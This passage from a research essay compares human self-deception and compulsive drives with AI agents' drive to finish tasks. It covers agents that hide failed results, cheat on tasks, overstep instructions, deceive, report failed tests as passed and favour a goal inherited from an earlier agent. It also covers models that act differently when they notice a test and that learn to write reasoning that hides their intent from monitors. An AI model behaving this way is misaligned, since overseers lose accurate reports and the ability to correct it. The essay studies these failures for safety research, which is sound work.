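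Researchers could ask the model to judge the same experiments, presented as somebody else's work. If it still overlooks the problem, it probably doesn't understand the statistics. If it spots the problem at once, it probably applied a lower standard to its own result. If it was concealing the problem, its notes would mention the failed attempts or the doubt, and it would have deliberately left them out of the write-up.

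Another possibility is that training has taught models to write cheerful summaries whatever happened. Researchers could test this by asking a model to show that a method doesn't work. A model driven to deliver what the task calls for should exaggerate the method's failure, while one with a habit of cheerful reporting should still make the method look better than it is.

### Base rates, selection and the missing comparison

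A count of incidents is hard to interpret unless we know how many tasks the agents attempted. Anthropic gives rates for some kinds of behavior, but not for the few dozen significant incidents. Its rates also include only what the monitoring detected. If monitoring catches one in five cover-ups, the true rate is five times the reported one, and the best-hidden cases are the most likely to be missing.

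The companies also decide what to investigate and publish. They may leave out embarrassing cases, or choose striking ones that make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. Even a company that publishes everything it finds can miss a lot. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely, but missed the most concerning behavior that appeared later. Many of the worst behaviors are rare, and the automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well.

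Controlled tests have a different problem, because models often recognize them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that a judge found awareness of being tested had affected a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. According to the blog post, Anthropic says almost nothing about how this changed the model's behavior. Anthropic did estimate the effect for an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing patterns related to being tested. Misbehavior increased moderately but stayed below the level Opus 4.6 showed without any suppression.

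The most serious gap is that no one has compared these agents with a model that has the same abilities but no special drive to finish. Anthropic came closest by comparing Mythos Preview with its base model, the version before post-training. The company cut off sessions just before a trained model misbehaved and had each version continue. The trained version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or destroy things. This suggests that post-training strengthened a tendency to get tasks done by whatever means, without making the model more harmful in general.

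The comparison is rough, because a base model continues whatever text it receives, and these sessions may already have contained hints of the later misbehavior. Anthropic also traced some of the behavior to training examples that rewarded something very similar, which supports local habits over a general drive as the explanation. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. One copy would get a high score only by finishing, while the other would get an equally high score by stopping to ask when it met a restriction. If the two copies were equally capable but only the first invented ways around new restrictions, the drive to finish would be the most likely cause.

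## Where the human parallel breaks

Even if a clean experiment showed that an agent has a drive to finish its tasks, that drive might work differently from a person's. Some differences between models and people weaken the five predictions, and others strengthen them.

Humans and models differ in what keeps a drive active. A smoker can crave nicotine for hours, whatever she is reading or talking about. Anthropic found no lasting emotional state of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how close models stayed to their usual assistant persona during simulated conversations. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation, and the persona's earlier position seemed to matter much less. But a model's context can preserve a tendency. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told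 to invest for profit and then pressed to favor the environment. Most of the recent models kept to profit for all 30 steps, but several drifted after taking over from an older model that had already drifted. A strong drive should therefore be less likely to crowd out other considerations in an agent whose context keeps changing than in one that keeps rereading a long record of its own failures.

### Persuading a grader

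Von Hippel and Trivers think people deceive themselves because sincere belief hides the signs of lying. A model has no face or voice to give it away, but training can create a similar pressure if graders read what the model writes. Suppose an honest report of a doubtful repair scores 4 points, while a confident false report scores 8 if the grader believes it and 0 otherwise. The false report scores better on average if graders believe it more than half the time. If graders also read the chain of thought and mark down any sign of intent to mislead, training will favor reasoning that reaches the false report sincerely, or at least appears to.

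The first part of this happens in practice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a small Llama model as a shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, which the cheapest product might or might not have. When the model had no information about the feature, the share of responses claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% before this training to 84.5% afterwards. When the model had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

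To find out whether the model had come to believe its claims, Liang and colleagues also put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They measure indifference to truth as

index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. After the training, the models asserted things much more often, especially things they gave a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. This looks more like indifference than self-deception.

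However, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises an objection to a similar experiment that also applies here. A model's answer to a later, easier question shows what it favors at that point, which may not be what it believed when it gave the earlier answer. Similarly, the player may admit over breakfast that she was always going to be tired, but that doesn't prove she knew it at half past midnight.

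Reading a model's internal activity avoids part of this problem. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, although the model played the character convincingly. A more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that produces emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

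Some kinds of training change only what a model says, while others also seem to change what it represents as true. But the probes may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it, and nobody has used them on a model with a trained drive, such as Howe and Carroll's. Self-deception in models is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

Whether the model is sincere may not matter much for the predictions. Graders who read justifications reward good ones, which strengthens the prediction that more capable models will justify themselves better without becoming less biased. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes similarly expects that an AI that ruthlessly aims to please people with its answers will try to convince them rather than be scrupulously correct. Grading also weakens the prediction that excuses become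 more strained as the conflict grows. Graders will mark down strained excuses, so training may make the excuses less strained without reducing the bias.

### Whether a model has a self-image to protect

People also rationalize to keep a good opinion of themselves. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance to test whether a model does anything similar. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to set the essay aside and give its true opinion of him. Its ratings moved toward the position it had just argued.

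People's opinions shift more toward an essay they wrote when they think they chose to write it. In a second experiment, with 900 trials, GPT-4o was either ordered to write a particular essay about Putin or told that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. After a favorable essay, its opinion of Putin was 2.7 standard deviations above the control group's when it was told it could choose and 2.0 when it wasn't. After an unfavorable one, its opinion was 1.8 and 1.4 standard deviations below, respectively.

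Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may be carry-over, since a model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it. But they argue that carry-over shouldn't depend on having a choice, and that the model has something that functions like a self. A reply, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objects that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers even if the model has nothing like a self. The objection is strong because people in human writing often choose to say something and then stand by it, and a model could copy this pattern. Researchers could test this by showing the model the same exchange as a record of someone else choosing and writing the essay. If the model's own opinion of Putin still shifted by as much, it wouldn't be protecting an image of itself.

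Models can also be attached to an identity. According to the blog post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, a model may prefer to keep the identity its instructions give it when offered another, even if that identity contradicts itself. The pattern is weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But keeping whatever identity the prompt supplies is more like staying in a role than defending a reputation built over a lifetime.

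If models have no self-image, two of the predictions become less likely. The financial advisers stopped giving biased advice when they had no justification for it, perhaps because they could no longer see themselves as honest. A model without that concern might continue without an excuse, so its excuses wouldn't have to become strained first. Rewarding a model for accuracy before it sees the evidence might also help less. An adviser who has already formed an honest opinion may be ashamed to contradict it for money, but a model that is indifferent to the truth can form the opinion and ignore it.

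### Training compared with upbringing and therapy

Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's reasoning together with the conclusion it leads to, and does so far more often than any upbringing could. In Howe and Carroll's training on questions about risk, a model made about 37,000 attempts at one kind of decision. If the player made up one excuse a night for staying up, she would need about a century to produce as many. Her excuses also have consequences, such as a bad meeting, whereas the model was rewarded only for its recommendation.

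This much practice on one kind of task should produce habits. A model may learn a few excuses that fit most cases and use them whether the conflict is slight or severe, or learn one route to its reward so well that it never looks for another. Narrow training therefore weakens the predictions that involve strained excuses and a drive leading a model to new means. The opposite may happen when developers train an agent on thousands of different tasks that share only a reward for finishing, because varied training favors planning over habit.

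Developers can also correct a tendency more directly than any therapist can. Nobody can directly cap the strength of the player's wish to keep playing, but Lu and colleagues did something similar to models. At each step, they measured how strongly the model's internal activity pointed toward its usual assistant persona. If the measurement fell below a set minimum, they added just enough activity to bring it back up, and otherwise they left the model alone.

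This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that told a model to play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on tests of abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. The figure may be a little too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests. They were also holding a whole persona in place, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a narrow drive. Suppressing a pattern too strongly can also do harm, as when Qwen began to report that failed tests had passed.

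The prediction that the drive will find new means is weaker if training corrects the drive itself, but penalizing individual workarounds leaves the drive in place. Training also strengthens the prediction about rewarding accuracy, because developers can reward it thousands of times instead of promising a prize once. However, they can do this only where graders can check accuracy, and on other questions they may end up rewarding persuasion.

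### What models inherit from human writing

Models may write excuses simply because people do. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated where models get human-like biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each to follow instructions, once with its own usual examples and once with the other's. They then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. The models' overall patterns of bias depended mainly on which pretrained model they had started from, rather than on which instruction examples they had been trained on.

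This suggests that models acquire much of their bias before developers start to shape their behavior. The experiment can't show that human writing is the source, though, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training data. Preferring a 90% survival rate also doesn't involve wanting any particular conclusion.

Lu and colleagues found something similar for the assistant persona. When they pushed base models, which have had no post-training, toward that persona, the models more often described themselves as people in helpful professions, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training apparently builds the assistant partly out of human characters, and the assistant may pick up their ways of explaining a late report along with their helpfulness.

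A model that imitates people will write strained excuses where people would, and better ones as its writing improves. This strengthens the predictions about how its excuses will look, but it also makes such excuses poor evidence of a drive, because imitation alone could produce them. A better test would use conflicts that people never face and so have never written excuses for. For example, researchers could reward a model for using as many tokens as possible, give it a length limit, and see whether its excuses for exceeding the limit become more strained as the limit gets stricter.

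In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations have to be for it to be safe. Motivations are human-like in this sense if they are built from human concepts, even if people don't share them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched the human one. Carlsmith compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that happened to match honesty throughout training. The second AI may still be honest in every situation that matters. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses, even though they misclassify some specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

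Carlsmith thinks this works best when a motivation rules out certain actions. An honest person rejects the dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. Because she isn't searching for the most honest thing she could say, a small flaw in her idea of honesty does limited damage. The danger is greater when an AI pursues a distant goal very ingeniously, because it may find a harmful route that its rules don't cover.

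Carlsmith also points out that most of the bad behavior seen so far has served goals people can recognize, such as finishing the task or being helpful, but still thinks it quite plausible that the underlying motivations are strange. If they are, developers will find it harder to predict what a drive will lead to. A programmer wants her tests to pass, but a model's drive might be for something that usually accompanies a pass, such as the word "success" on the screen. The model could then pursue it in new ways that no programmer would think to guard against, because they wouldn't achieve anything a person would want.

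### Approval as a human motive

Most people care what others think of them even when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward. When someone we are paying attention to thinks about us and feels good, our brain produces a reward. The effect then spreads to people we merely imagine, so we feel proud of following a rule even when we are alone. Byrnes thinks this is also the source of most of our self-image.

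If somebody pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want to be noticed following them. The human reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as her visible behavior.

Byrnes thinks language models behave to some extent as if they had this motive, because they imitate people who have it. People disagree about whether the resemblance will last as models become more capable, and Byrnes takes no side. AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning would lack the motive unless programmers added it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

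The motive matters for planning because people seldom carry out plans that nobody would admire. According to Byrnes, a woman who gives something up now to buy a car in three months is usually already enjoying her pride in the plan. A clever plan to get something shameful offers no such pride. This may be part of why the player would move a meeting for her game but wouldn't forge a doctor's note. A model without the motive would evaluate both plans by how well they would work. That difference strengthens the prediction that a drive leads to new ways of satisfying it.

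The desire for approval also sets people against their own drives. An alcoholic who takes Antabuse wants a drink but doesn't want to want it. Byrnes expects an AI without this motive to have few such conflicts, so that reflecting on its desires would mostly make it better at satisfying them. All of this depends on a theory of the brain that Byrnes presents as a hypothesis, and it fits current language models less well than the systems Byrnes has in mind.

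### Missing restraints and their substitutes

A person eventually has to sleep, but a model doesn't tire and can keep trying for as long as its developers let it run. Suppose each new idea for getting past a lock has a 1% chance of working. Someone who gives up after ten ideas gets through about 10% of the time, while a model that tries 300 gets through about 95% of the time. Because persistence alone makes success more likely, success after 300 attempts is weaker evidence of planning than success after two.

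A narrow drive doesn't wear down a model's abilities the way addiction wears down a person's. OpenAI found that long tasks can make a model forget instructions, but this doesn't reliably restrain the drive, because the model may forget the instruction that was holding it back.

Shame may also be less reliable in a model. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. In the *Notes*, he worries that this works only because being caught is conceivable, and that an AI far more capable than the people around it could rule that out. However, people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who won't catch them lying. Byrnes wavered on this question for a long time.

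Other people restrain a person by noticing what she is doing, but even her family can only guess what she is thinking. Developers can read a model's chain of thought and rerun the model many times from the moment before it acted. But the written reasoning may leave out what led the model to act. Howe and Carroll found that a capable model could recognize motivated reasoning in a smaller one, but they doubt whether any model can do so accurately for the most capable models. If developers also use the reasoning to grade the model, they may teach it to write reasoning that looks innocent.

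Most models also work in short episodes, with no memory carried from one to the next. A drive that has to start again each time can't carry out a plan that takes months. Menon and colleagues note that agents currently struggle to keep a goal over a long context, which limits the risk from deception, and that this protection would disappear with better agents.

Ending an episode doesn't help much if the next agent inherits the record. In one test, an older model first had to invest for low emissions and later switch to profit. Newer models that took over after the switch mostly recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Short episodes therefore weaken the prediction about new means mainly for plans that need a lot of time, and only if nothing passes the last agent's aims on to the next.

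| Difference | Effect on the predictions | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| A model's tendency depends on its context, not on bodily signals | Crowding out of other considerations is less likely to last, unless the context keeps triggering the tendency | Fairly well for emotions and personas; untested for trained drives |
| Graders read and reward justifications | Capable models justify themselves better; excuses show less strain | Good evidence that rewarding satisfaction increases false claims in small models; weak evidence of self-deception |
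| A model may have no self-image | Excuses need not become strained; rewarding accuracy early may help less | Disputed |
| Training repeats one kind of decision thousands of times | New means are less likely after narrow training, more likely after varied training | The repetition is certain; its effect on new means is untested |
| Developers can correct a tendency directly | New means are less likely if the correction reaches the drive; rewarding accuracy can work better where graders can check it | Fairly well for personas; untested for narrow drives |
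| Models learn from human writing | Excuses look human, but are weaker evidence of a drive | Moderately, from experiments on other biases |
| A model's motivations may be built from non-human concepts | New means are harder to predict | Plausible; most bad behavior so far has had recognizable goals |
| A model may not care about approval | New means are more likely | Mainly theoretical |
| A model doesn't tire, and a drive doesn't wear down its abilities | Getting past obstacles is more likely | Well for tirelessness; long tasks can still impair a model |
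| Others can read a model's reasoning, and its episodes are short | Long plans are less likely to succeed | Moderately; longer tasks and inherited records weaken both restraints |
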